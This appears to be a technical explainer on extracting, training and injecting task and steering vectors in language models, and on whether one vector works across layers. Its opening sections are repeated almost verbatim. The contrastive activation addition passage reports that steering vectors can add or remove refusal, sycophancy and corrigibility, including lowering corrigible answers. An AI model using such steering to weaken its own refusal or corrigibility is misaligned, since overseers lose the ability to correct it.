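# Task vectors in language models: how they are extracted from activations, and whether one vector can serve every layer

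## What is a task vector, and what would it mean for one to work at every layer?

A task vector is a list of numbers that makes a language model carry out a task, such as translating a word or naming its opposite, when added to the model's internal state. The prompt then needs no instructions or examples. Researchers get these vectors either by recording the internal state of a model that has examples in its prompt, or by training the vector itself. In most work each vector belongs to one layer, and researchers have to search for a layer where it works well. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a separate vector for every layer of the models they studied. They wrote that a single "generalist" vector would be more practical, but left it for future work.

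Antonyms make a simple case. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, collected prompts that list words with their opposites and end on a new word. They ran these prompts through GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and averaged its internal state at the last position of each prompt, at layer 12. Then they gave GPT-J a word with no examples at all and added the average back in at layer 12. GPT-J now produced the opposite 24.3% of the time. A more selective recipe, the function vector, sums the average outputs of a few components of the model instead of averaging the whole state, and it did better. After the words *The word "x", means*, GPT-J gave an antonym of x for 1.5% of test words without the function vector and for 55.2% with it. (These were words whose opposites GPT-J could already give after seeing ten examples, so the vector brings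 out an ability that the model has. It doesn't teach a new one.)

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Eiffel tower" may come apart into "Eif", "fel" and "tower". The model starts by turning each token into a vector, its embedding, which in Microsoft's small model Phi-2 has 2,560 numbers. A stack of layers then reworks these vectors, 32 layers in Phi-2 and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) that processes every token on its own. Both kinds of component add their output to what was there before. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the vector for the last token after layer l is

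hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where mₗ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and aₗⱼ the output of attention head j. The vector hₗ goes by the name of activation or hidden state, and the running sum that it belongs to is the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix multiplies the final activation and yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the likelier the model is to produce it next.

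Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector added at layer 9 is still part of the sum at layers 10 and 20, unless a later component cancels it. The activation also has the same number of entries at every layer, so one can compute a vector at layer 12 and add it at layer 20. It may not do anything useful there, because layer 21 has different weights from layer 13 and may respond to different directions.

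The example prompts in the antonym case rely on in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can produce "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), who use this example in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argue that the earlier layers compress the examples into one vector at the final arrow, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query. A prompt without examples, such as "Corn →" alone, is called zero-shot. Task vectors are usually tested on zero-shot prompts because nothing else there indicates what the task is.

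### Adding the vector

The basic intervention is one line:

h ← h + αv

The model runs normally up to the injection layer. There the experimenter replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the task vector, and the remaining layers compute from the result. The source layer is the layer v was extracted from or trained for. In standard practice, the source and injection layers are the same.

The number α sets the strength. Only the product αv enters the model, so doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α. A negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction, which makes more sense for behaviours than for tasks. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) both added and subtracted vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. Text quality fell when they made α too large. Vectors like these, which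 are added to activations to change what a model does, are called steering vectors. A task vector is a steering vector that triggers a task.

The effect of a given strength also depends on the layer. Panickssery and colleagues point out that the residual stream generally grows in length, roughly exponentially, from the first layer to the last, so a vector of fixed length is larger relative to the activations at an early layer than at a late one. Their search for the best layer used the same multiplier at every layer, and they concede that this could have skewed the result. One remedy is to scale the vector to the activations. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, scale each direction by the standard deviation of the model's activations along it, so that α = 1 always means one standard deviation. Without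 a correction like this, a vector that appears to fail at layer 25 may only be too small for that layer.

The experimenter also has to choose a token position. Todd and colleagues add the vector at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every token after the user's prompt. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) treat both the set of layers and the set of positions as free choices in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*.

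Hendel and colleagues do something slightly different, known as patching. They run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query ("Plum →") and save the activation of the arrow at some layer. Then they run it on the real query alone and *overwrite* the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one:

h ← v

The model loses what it had computed at that position up to that layer, so it doesn't matter which token was there. Later layers can still use the query only because attention lets them read it from its own position.

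Patching can be written as addition, since h + (v − h) = v, and Yang and colleagues write it that way when they compare methods. But the difference v − h depends on h, so it changes with every query, whereas a task vector in the additive sense is the same for all queries. When an activation is patched into a different layer, it brings everything from its source layer, including the typical length of that layer's activations, and replaces everything the injection layer had, while an added vector leaves the injection layer's contents in place. So a result about patching across layers does not necessarily hold for adding across layers, or vice versa.

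Ilharco and colleagues coined the term "task vector" for the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its original weights. This vector has one entry for each of the model's weights, and adding it changes the model permanently. Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name because their motivation was similar, but they used it for a vector of activations, which is what "task vector" always means from here on.

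### Four meanings of "layer-general"

The claim that a task vector is general across layers could be about the geometry of several vectors from different layers, or about the effect of inserting one vector at different layers. Either kind of generality can hold without the other.

The geometrical claim is that vectors made separately at different layers point the same way. Call this shared direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

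cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It does not depend on their lengths. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of 0, so a value of 0.3 is much higher than chance would produce. Testing whether vectors share a direction only requires computing and comparing them, without intervening on the model.

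To say that a vector transfers between layers is to make a causal claim, which can be tested by extracting a vector at layer 10, adding it only at layer 20, and checking whether the model performs the task. The transferred vector might only work better than no vector, or it might work as well as one extracted at layer 20. One vector could replace a whole set only if it matched each layer's own vector. Transfer may also work in only one direction, so a vector from layer 20 may fail at layer 10 even if one from layer 10 works at layer 20.

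One can also add the same vector at many layers in a single run. I'll call this simultaneous injection because it has no established name.

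## What is a task vector, and what would it mean for one to work at every layer?

A task vector is a list of numbers that makes a language model carry out a task, such as translating a word or naming its opposite, when added to the model's internal state during a run. The prompt then needs no instructions or examples. Researchers get these vectors either by recording the internal state of a model that has examples in its prompt, or by training the vector itself. In most work, each vector belongs to one layer of the model, and researchers have to search for a layer where it works well. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a separate vector for every layer of the models they studied. They wrote that a single "generalist" vector would be more practical, but left it for future work.

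Antonyms make a simple case. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, collected prompts that list words with their opposites and end on a new word. They ran these prompts through GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and averaged its internal state at the last position of each prompt, at layer 12. Then they gave GPT-J a word with no examples at all and added the average back in at layer 12. GPT-J now produced the opposite 24.3% of the time. A more selective recipe, the function vector, sums the average outputs of a few components of the model instead of averaging the whole state, and it did better. After the words *The word "x", means*, GPT-J gave an antonym of x for 1.5% of test words without the function vector and for 55.2% with it. (These were words whose opposites GPT-J could already give after ten examples, so the vector brings out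 an ability that the model has. It doesn't teach a new one.)

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Eiffel tower" may come apart into "Eif", "fel" and "tower". The model starts by turning each token into a vector, its embedding, which in Microsoft's small model Phi-2 has 2,560 numbers. A stack of layers then reworks these vectors, 32 layers in Phi-2 and 28 in GPT-J. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) that processes every token on its own. Both kinds of component add their output to what was there before. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the vector for the last token after layer l is

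hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where mₗ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and aₗⱼ the output of attention head j. The vector hₗ goes by the name of activation or hidden state, and the running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix multiplies the final activation and yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the likelier the model is to produce it next.

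Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector added at layer 9 is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a component in between cancels it. The activation also has the same number of entries at every layer, so a vector computed at layer 12 can be added at layer 20. It may not do anything useful there, though, because layer 21 has different weights from layer 13 and may respond to different directions.

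The antonym prompts rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) give the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can complete with "Yellow". They argue that the earlier layers compress the examples into one vector at the final arrow, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query. A prompt with no examples, such as "Corn →" alone, is zero-shot. Task vectors are usually tested on zero-shot prompts because these hardly indicate what the task is.

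### Adding the vector

The basic intervention is one line:

h ← h + αv

The model runs normally up to a chosen layer, called the injection layer. There the experimenter replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the task vector, and the remaining layers compute from the changed activation. The source layer is the layer whose activations v was extracted from, or the layer v was trained for. In standard practice, the source and injection layers are the same.

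The number α sets the strength. Only the product αv enters the model, so doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α. A negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction, which makes more sense for behaviours than for tasks. Any vector added to activations to change what a model does is called a steering vector, and a task vector is the kind that triggers a task. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, and both added and subtracted them. Text quality fell when they raised the multiplier too far.

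The right strength also varies with depth. Panickssery and colleagues point out that the residual stream generally grows in length, roughly exponentially, from the first layer to the last, so a vector of fixed length is large relative to the activations at an early layer and small at a late one. Their search for the best layer used the same multiplier at every layer, which they acknowledge could have skewed the result. One remedy is to scale the vector to the activations. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) scales each direction by the standard deviation of the model's activations along it, so that α = 1 always means one standard deviation. Without some such correction, a vector that appears to fail at layer 25 may only be too small for that layer.

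The experimenter also has to choose a token position. Todd and colleagues add the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every token after the user's prompt. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) train their vectors and treat both the layers and the positions as free choices.

Hendel and colleagues do something slightly different, known as patching. They run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query ("Plum →") and save the activation of the arrow at some layer. Then they run it on the real query alone and *overwrite* the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one:

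h ← v

What the model had computed at that position up to that layer is lost, so it doesn't matter which token was there. The query still has an influence only because attention heads in later layers can copy information about it from its own position.

Patching can be written as addition, since h + (v − h) = v, and Yang and colleagues write it this way when they compare methods. But the difference v − h depends on h, so it changes with every query, whereas a task vector in the additive sense is the same for all queries. When a vector is moved between layers, patching replaces the injection layer's activation at that position with everything the source layer's activation contained, including its typical length. Adding a vector leaves the injection layer's own contents in place. A result about patching across layers therefore does not automatically hold for adding across layers, or the reverse.

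Ilharco and colleagues coined the name "task vector" for a direction in the space of a model's *weights*. It is the difference between the model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its original weights. Such a vector has as many entries as the model has weights, and adding it to the weights gives a different model. Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name because their motivation was similar, but their vectors, like those of Todd and colleagues, change activations during a run and leave the weights alone.

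### Four meanings of "layer-general"

A claim that a task vector is general across layers could be about how vectors from different layers compare geometrically, or about what happens when a vector from one layer is used at another.

The geometrical claim is that vectors made separately at different layers point the same way. Call this shared direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

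cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, regardless of their lengths. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02, so a value of 0.3 may look low but is far above what chance would produce. Testing for shared direction only requires computing the vectors and comparing them, without intervening on the model.

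The claim that a task vector transfers between layers is causal, so testing it requires an intervention, such as extracting a vector at layer 10, adding it only at layer 20, and checking whether the model performs the task. The transferred vector might only do better than no vector, or it might do as well as a vector extracted at layer 20. Only the second result would let one vector replace a whole set. Transfer may also work in only one direction, so that a vector from layer 10 works at layer 20 but one from layer 20 has no effect at layer 10.

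Simultaneous injection means adding the same vector at many layers in a single run. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so later layers receive the accumulated copies. A vector that works at one layer may work poorly under these conditions. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a function vector reached 37.30% accuracy when injected at layer 16, but only 6.05% when injected at every fourth layer. Their trained vectors performed far better across many layers, but each layer had its own vector, so that result doesn't show whether a single shared vector would work.

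The remaining meaning, any-layer input, comes from Morand and colleagues' work on names. They take the activation of a name's last token, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", at some layer. In a fresh run, they insert that activation at the bottom of the model, where a word's embedding would normally go, along with a trained task vector in its own slot. The model then generates the whole name. The task vector always enters at the same place, so "layer" here refers to where the name's activation came from. A task vector is general in this sense if it works with activations from any layer.

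Task vectors made at different layers can transfer perfectly between those layers without sharing a direction. In an invented model, each activation is just two numbers, (a, b). The layers between 10 and 20 leave the activation unchanged, and the layers after 20 raise the score of the right answer by a + b. If the vector made at layer 10 is (1, 0) and the one made at layer 20 is (0, 1), they are perpendicular, but adding either one at either layer raises the score by 1.

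In a modified version of the model, the layers between 10 and 20 add a to b, and the layers after 20 respond only to b. The vector from layer 10 is (10, 0) and the vector from layer 20 is (10, 3), so their cosine similarity is 0.96. Each works at its own layer. The layer-10 vector raises the score by 10 when added at layer 10, because the layers in between add its first number to its second, and the layer-20 vector raises the score by 3 when added at layer 20. But the layer-10 vector doesn't change the score when added at layer 20, because the remaining layers respond only to the second number, the small component in which the two vectors differ.

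In the original version of the model, a vector can also work at each layer alone but fail when added at both at once. Adding (1, 0) at one layer raises the score by 1, and adding it at both raises the score by 2, which is a problem if an increase of 1 is about right but an increase of 2 garbles the text. Halving α would fix this here, because nothing changes the first copy before the second is added. In a real model, the layers in between transform the first copy, so there may be no single rescaling that is enough.

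Real vectors show such gaps too. Panickssery and colleagues found that their vectors become less similar as the source layers get farther apart, but a vector from layer 13 of Llama 2 still steered the model when applied at several other layers. The vectors that Morand and colleagues trained for different layers of Phi-2 are not particularly similar either, but the one trained for layer 20 produced sensible names, including "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower", from activations taken at other depths. They show this on only one sentence, "The City of Lights iconic landmark", so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Even a full measurement of that kind would not test transfer, because their vector enters the model only at the bottom.

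## How is a task vector extracted from activations?

Every extraction method starts by running a language model on prompts that demonstrate a task and recording some of its activations. These activations encode much besides the task, including the query word and the format of the prompt, and the methods differ mainly in how they remove this other information. They also differ in how many layers they record from. Some take a vector from a single layer, function vectors can combine activations from several layers, and in-context vectors are a set with one vector per layer.

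### Saving or averaging the activation at one layer

Hendel and colleagues use patching to extract a task vector from only one prompt, which contains examples and a dummy query. The vector is the activation of the prompt's last arrow at some layer L. They then copy it into a run on the real query without the examples.

Hendel and colleagues save the activation from a prompt that ends in a dummy query, such as "Plum →", so that it can't contain the answer to the real query, "Corn →". An activation saved from the real query might encode "Yellow" instead of the task, because the model may already have computed part of the answer by layer L. They also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query, but this worked poorly.

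They tested the method on 18 tasks, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet, translating a word or giving a country's capital, and on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Every answer was a single token. They chose L by comparing layers on a separate development set. On average, patching kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, accuracy was only 10–20%. The results for LLaMA 13B show how much this varies by task:

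| Task | No examples, no vector | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 15% | 79% | 87% |

In some cases, the task vector works less well than the averages suggest. For example, Pythia 2.8B correctly translated English words into Spanish 76% of the time with examples but only 26% of the time with the task vector.

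Nothing in these prompts conflicted with the vector, so Hendel and colleagues also gave the model examples of one task and patched in the vector of another. With examples of the next-letter task and the vector for uppercase letters, the model produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time. With examples that turn verbs into the past tense and the vector for "-ing" forms, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The patched vector mostly overrode the examples, even though later layers could still attend to them.

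A vector from one prompt also reflects the examples in that prompt. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different examples and a different dummy query, and found that vectors for the same task lay closer to each other than to those for other tasks. This makes it reasonable to average them:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ h_L(pᵢ)

where p₁ to p_N are prompts for the same task. Averaging weakens whatever is peculiar to one prompt and keeps what the prompts have in common. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, describe this average over arrow tokens at one layer as the typical way to collect task vectors. They use layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, a small model from Google.

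Weighted averages can also mix tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, extracted two vectors from Llama-3 8B, v₁ for copying the first of two numbers and v₂ for copying the second. When they patched in λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂, with λ between 0 and 1, the model could give substantial probability to both answers at once. Patching in these averages also led the model to put more probability on irrelevant answers than prompts with mixed examples did, so averaging vectors only roughly reproduces the effect of such a prompt.

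Each of these vectors comes from a single layer, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions later work that improved task vectors by combining hidden states from several layers and several arrow tokens.

### Summing the outputs of attention heads

An average over prompts still contains everything the prompts share, including what is unrelated to the task. Todd and colleagues tested such layer averages in GPT-J on six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. Adding the averages to zero-shot prompts at layer 9 raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successful if it gives higher accuracy than the zero-shot prompt and comes close to the accuracy with examples, and these averages clearly fall short of that standard.

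Hendel and colleagues got much better results from the same model, including 72% for capitals and 68% for antonyms. But they searched for the best layer and overwrote the activation, whereas Todd and colleagues added to it. The datasets also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these choices.

Todd and colleagues' own remedy, the function vector, keeps only the outputs of attention heads that affect the answer. They looked at heads because these are the components that move information from the examples to the last token. The recipe has five steps:

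1. Run the model on 100 prompts for a task, each with ten examples, and average the output of every head at the last token. For head j in layer l, call this average āₗⱼ.
2. Make new prompts in which the examples have shuffled answers, so that "hot" may stand next to "small" and "big" next to "cold". Record the probability that the model assigns to the right answer for the query.
3. Run each shuffled prompt again, replacing the output of one head with its average from step 1. The rise in the right answer's probability is the head's causal indirect effect.
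4. Average this effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all tasks, and rank the heads.
5. Add up the averages āₗⱼ of the top heads.

In symbols, for a shuffled prompt p̃ with right answer y, the causal indirect effect (CIE) and the function vector v are

CIE(aₗⱼ) = P(y | p̃, with aₗⱼ replaced by āₗⱼ) − P(y | p̃)

v = Σ āₗⱼ, summed over the top heads

The shuffled prompts keep the task's format and vocabulary but remove the relation between inputs and answers, so a head scores high if its output restores that relation. Todd and colleagues used the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, since adding more helped little on most tasks. They used 20 heads for Llama 2 7B and 100 for Llama 2 70B. Because the ranking averages over tasks, the same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses the same scoring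 method with 37 tasks and 100 prompts per task.

The ranking covers the heads of all layers together, so the sum in step 5 can include a head from layer 8 and another from layer 15. A function vector therefore has no single source layer, but Todd and colleagues add the whole sum at one layer, about a third of the way through the model. Some head outputs may then enter the residual stream earlier or later than they would in a normal run.

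They justify this by noting that all heads add to the same residual stream and that nearby layers share a common vector space. They cite earlier work in which swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changed little. The method therefore assumes some generality across layers, but only over a limited range, because the top heads in GPT-J cluster in the early-middle layers.

Function vectors did far better than layer averages. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks, before and after adding the function vector:

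| Model | Shuffled examples | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% → 90.8% | 5.5% → 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% → 90.7% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% → 96.5% | 8.2% → 83.8% |

As in the antonym test, the queries are ones that the model answers correctly after ten examples, so the 57.5% for GPT-J is the share of these queries that it also answers correctly with the vector, not its accuracy on all words. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the function vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. Accuracy again varied widely between tasks. In another experiment, GPT-J's function vectors reached 83.2% for capitals and only 19.7% for past tenses.

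Even the layer average reached 79.5% accuracy in GPT-J when the prompt contained shuffled examples. These examples already show the format and the kind of word that should come next, so less information has to come from the vector than on a zero-shot prompt.

The antonym result also led Todd and colleagues to conclude that the vector triggers a computation in the later layers, rather than turning one word into another by itself. Suppose that adding v were enough to turn the representation of "big" into that of "small". Because "big" is also the opposite of "small", adding v again would have to turn "small" back into "big". Then 2v = 0, so v would be zero and could not change anything.

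### Subtracting contrasting activations

Subtraction is another way to remove what prompts have in common. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, do this with a single pair of prompts, a method they call activation addition. One prompt p₊ has the wanted property and the other, p₋, has its opposite or lacks it. They pad the shorter prompt so that both have equally many tokens, run the model on each, and subtract the activations at one layer:

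v = h(p₊) − h(p₋)

They then multiply v by a coefficient c and add it to the activations of a new prompt at the same layer. The padded prompts usually have several tokens, so v is strictly speaking a short sequence of vectors, one per token position. When v was "Love" minus "Hate", the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

Turner and colleagues also subtracted the activations of a blank prompt from those of "weddings" and added the difference to the activations of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. This vector changes a text's topic, and "Love" minus "Hate" changes its mood. Neither change involves a task with one right answer per query, so we can't tell from these results how well the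 method would work for antonyms.

A single pair is cheap but noisy. "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and all of these differences end up in v. Panickssery and colleagues report that activation addition does not work consistently for different behaviours and is not robust to different prompts. Their contrastive activation addition averages over hundreds of pairs:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_L(qᵢ, positive answer) − h_L(qᵢ, negative answer)]

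Each qᵢ is a multiple-choice question. One asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept such changes, the positive prompt ends with the letter for "yes" and the negative prompt with the letter for "no". Panickssery and colleagues record both activations at that letter. The text before it is identical in both prompts, so its contribution cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. The letters themselves also contribute to the difference, but this contribution averages out if "A" is the positive answer in half of the pairs and "B" in the other half.

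In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector at layer 13 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 new questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The method was less reliable for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

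Activation addition and contrastive activation addition both extract each vector from a single layer. Neither method needs the search for important attention heads that function vectors require, but both need someone to choose an opposite for the wanted property. A task such as producing antonyms has no obvious opposite. One option is to contrast right answers with random ones, as in the experiments described next.

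### In-context vectors

Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou introduced in-context vectors, which also start from differences but use their principal direction. This is the direction along which the differences are largest overall. If d₁ to d_N are the differences for N pairs at one layer, the principal direction is the vector u of length 1 that maximises

Σᵢ (u·dᵢ)²

Both u and −u give the same sum, so the experimenter also has to choose the sign, for instance by requiring u to point the same way as the average difference. Because the sum uses squares, a pair with a large difference influences u more than it would influence a plain average. The length of u doesn't indicate how strong the effect should be, so the experimenter has to set the strength separately.

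In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) built task vectors from pairs of short question-and-answer texts. For antonyms and similar tasks, both texts contain the same input, but one gives the right output and the other gives a random string of one to five words. For changes of style, the pair is an original sentence and its rewritten version, such as a toxic sentence and a polite one.

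An in-context vector is a set of vectors, one for each layer, as in Yang and colleagues' test of trained vectors. Brumley and colleagues add these vectors to the residual stream at every layer and token position, but Panickssery and colleagues describe the original method as steering the attention activations instead.

### A worked extraction

In an invented model, each activation has three numbers. The first depends on the format of the prompt, the second on the task, and the third on the particular words in the prompt. All activations below are for the last token at layer 12. Three prompts with correct antonym examples give

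p₁ = (4, 3, 1), p₂ = (4, 1, 2), p₃ = (4, 2, 0)

Three matching prompts with random answers give

n₁ = (4, 1, 1), n₂ = (4, 0, 1), n₃ = (4, −1, 1)

A new zero-shot prompt gives h = (4, 0, 1). Suppose the model produces antonyms when the second number is about 2, but nonsense when the first number is far from 4.

The average of p₁, p₂ and p₃ is (4, 2, 1). Overwriting h with this average works, since the second number becomes 2 and the first stays at 4. *Adding* the average to h gives (8, 2, 2). The second number is right again, but the first has doubled, because both h and the average contain the prompt's format. A similar effect may partly explain why layer averages did so poorly in GPT-J, though they can be added at less than full strength.

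Subtracting removes the format:

p₁ − n₁ = (0, 2, 0), p₂ − n₂ = (0, 1, 1), p₃ − n₃ = (0, 3, −1)

If the experimenter has only the third pair, the vector is (0, 3, −1), which overshoots on the task and disturbs the third number. The average of all three differences is (0, 2, 0), because the disturbances of +1 and −1 cancel. The principal direction is about (0, 0.99, −0.16), tilted towards the third pair, which has the largest difference. Its length is 1, so it needs a strength of about 2 to have the same effect as the average.

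The function vector requires the outputs of individual heads. Suppose that the average (4, 2, 1) includes these three contributions, with the remaining (1, 0, 0.5) coming from other components:

| Head | Average output | Right answer's probability on shuffled prompts when this output is restored | Causal indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, layer 8 | (0, 1.5, 0) | 40% | 0.30 |
| Head B, layer 12 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 25% | 0.15 |
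| Head C, layer 5 | (3, 0, 0) | 11% | 0.01 |

The probability without any replacement is 10%. Head C has the largest output, but restoring it hardly helps the model find the right answer, so the recipe leaves it out. The sum of heads A and B is (0, 2, 0.5), and adding it to h gives (4, 2, 1.5). The results for the different recipes are:

| Recipe | Vector | Activation afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
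| Patching the average | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) | Layer 12 |
| Adding the average | (4, 2, 1) | (8, 2, 2) | Layer 12 |
| Function vector | (0, 2, 0.5) | (4, 2, 1.5) | Layers 8 and 12 |
| One difference (third pair) | (0, 3, −1) | (4, 3, 0) | Layer 12 |
| Mean of the differences | (0, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 1) | Layer 12 |
| Principal direction, strength 2 | (0, 1.97, −0.32) | (4, 1.97, 0.68) | Layer 12, with a further vector for every other layer |

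In a real model, the format, the task and the words are each spread over thousands of numbers, and they overlap, so no method separates them this cleanly.

### Function vectors compared with in-context vectors

Brumley and colleagues tested both methods mainly on Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four of their tasks required a precise output (antonyms, synonyms, capitalising a word and naming a country's capital). The other two required a change in style (making a toxic sentence inoffensive and continuing a negative review in a positive tone). They added function vectors at layer 11 only and in-context vectors at all layers. They also tuned the strength and number of pairs on each task for in-context vectors, but not for function vectors, because changing a function vector's strength made the text incoherent.

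Function vectors were more accurate than in-context vectors on all four precise tasks. On capitalisation, the model scored 28.8% without a vector and 97.1% with the function vector. The in-context vector first scored 25.9%, no better than using no vector, but reached 66.5% after Brumley and colleagues switched to pairs that contrast the right answer with a random string. So the way the pairs are written can determine whether an in-context vector improves accuracy.

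For the changes in style the order was reversed. The table shows the share of outputs that a classifier accepted as non-toxic or positive, using in-context vectors made from question-and-answer pairs. (The detoxification figures are for the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training.)

| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
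| Positive continuation | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

Function vectors pushed the model in the wrong direction on both tasks, although the detoxification result varied enormously between runs (a standard deviation of 33.1 points). The high scores for in-context vectors should be heavily discounted, because these vectors made the text much more repetitive and Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs above a minimum level of variety. One steered model's answer to a toxic sentence was "However, the law" written twice. Building the in-context vectors from plain pairs of original and rewritten sentences made the text much more fluent but the steering somewhat weaker. In-context vectors still beat function vectors on both style tasks.

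Part of the advantage of in-context vectors on style tasks may come from changing more layers and token positions than function vectors do, rather than from the principal direction. Brumley and colleagues tested the effect of the number of layers. In-context vectors became less effective on every task when added to fewer layers. Function vectors became less accurate on the precise tasks when added to several layers, but adding them to two middle layers improved performance on the style tasks by up to 21.36%.

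Function vectors may also fail when a task depends on many components, because they sum the outputs of only a few heads. Brumley and colleagues added up the causal indirect effects of the 20 most influential heads for each task. The total was high for capital cities, where function vectors work well, and low for detoxification, where they fail. Detoxification requires a change of tone, which may involve many more components. Six tasks and one family of models are too few to establish a general rule, but researchers can compute these scores before they build a function vector, and a low total is a reason to try a different extraction method.

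## Can a task vector be trained instead, and does it work better?

An extracted task vector will be poor if the model picks up the task poorly from examples or if the extraction method selects the wrong attention heads. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the vector instead. They add a vector θ to the model's activations and adjust it by gradient descent to make the right answer more probable. They call the result a learned task vector. On average across seven tasks, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answered correctly more than twice as often with a learned vector as with one extracted for the same layer.

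### The objective and one training step

The model's weights stay frozen and only θ changes. For a query x with the correct answer y, training minimises the loss

−log p(y | x, θ)

where p is the probability that the model gives to y when θ is added at a chosen layer and token position. The loss is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer, about 0.7 at a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 at 1%. For answers of several tokens, Yang and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens.

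For antonyms, with θ at layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers, one step goes like this:

1. Run the model up to layer 16 on "big Answer:", with no examples.
2. Add θ to the activation of the last token.
3. Run the remaining layers and read off the probability of "small".
4. Work backwards through these layers to get the gradient g, which says how fast the loss would rise if each entry of θ rose.
5. Move θ a little the other way: θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

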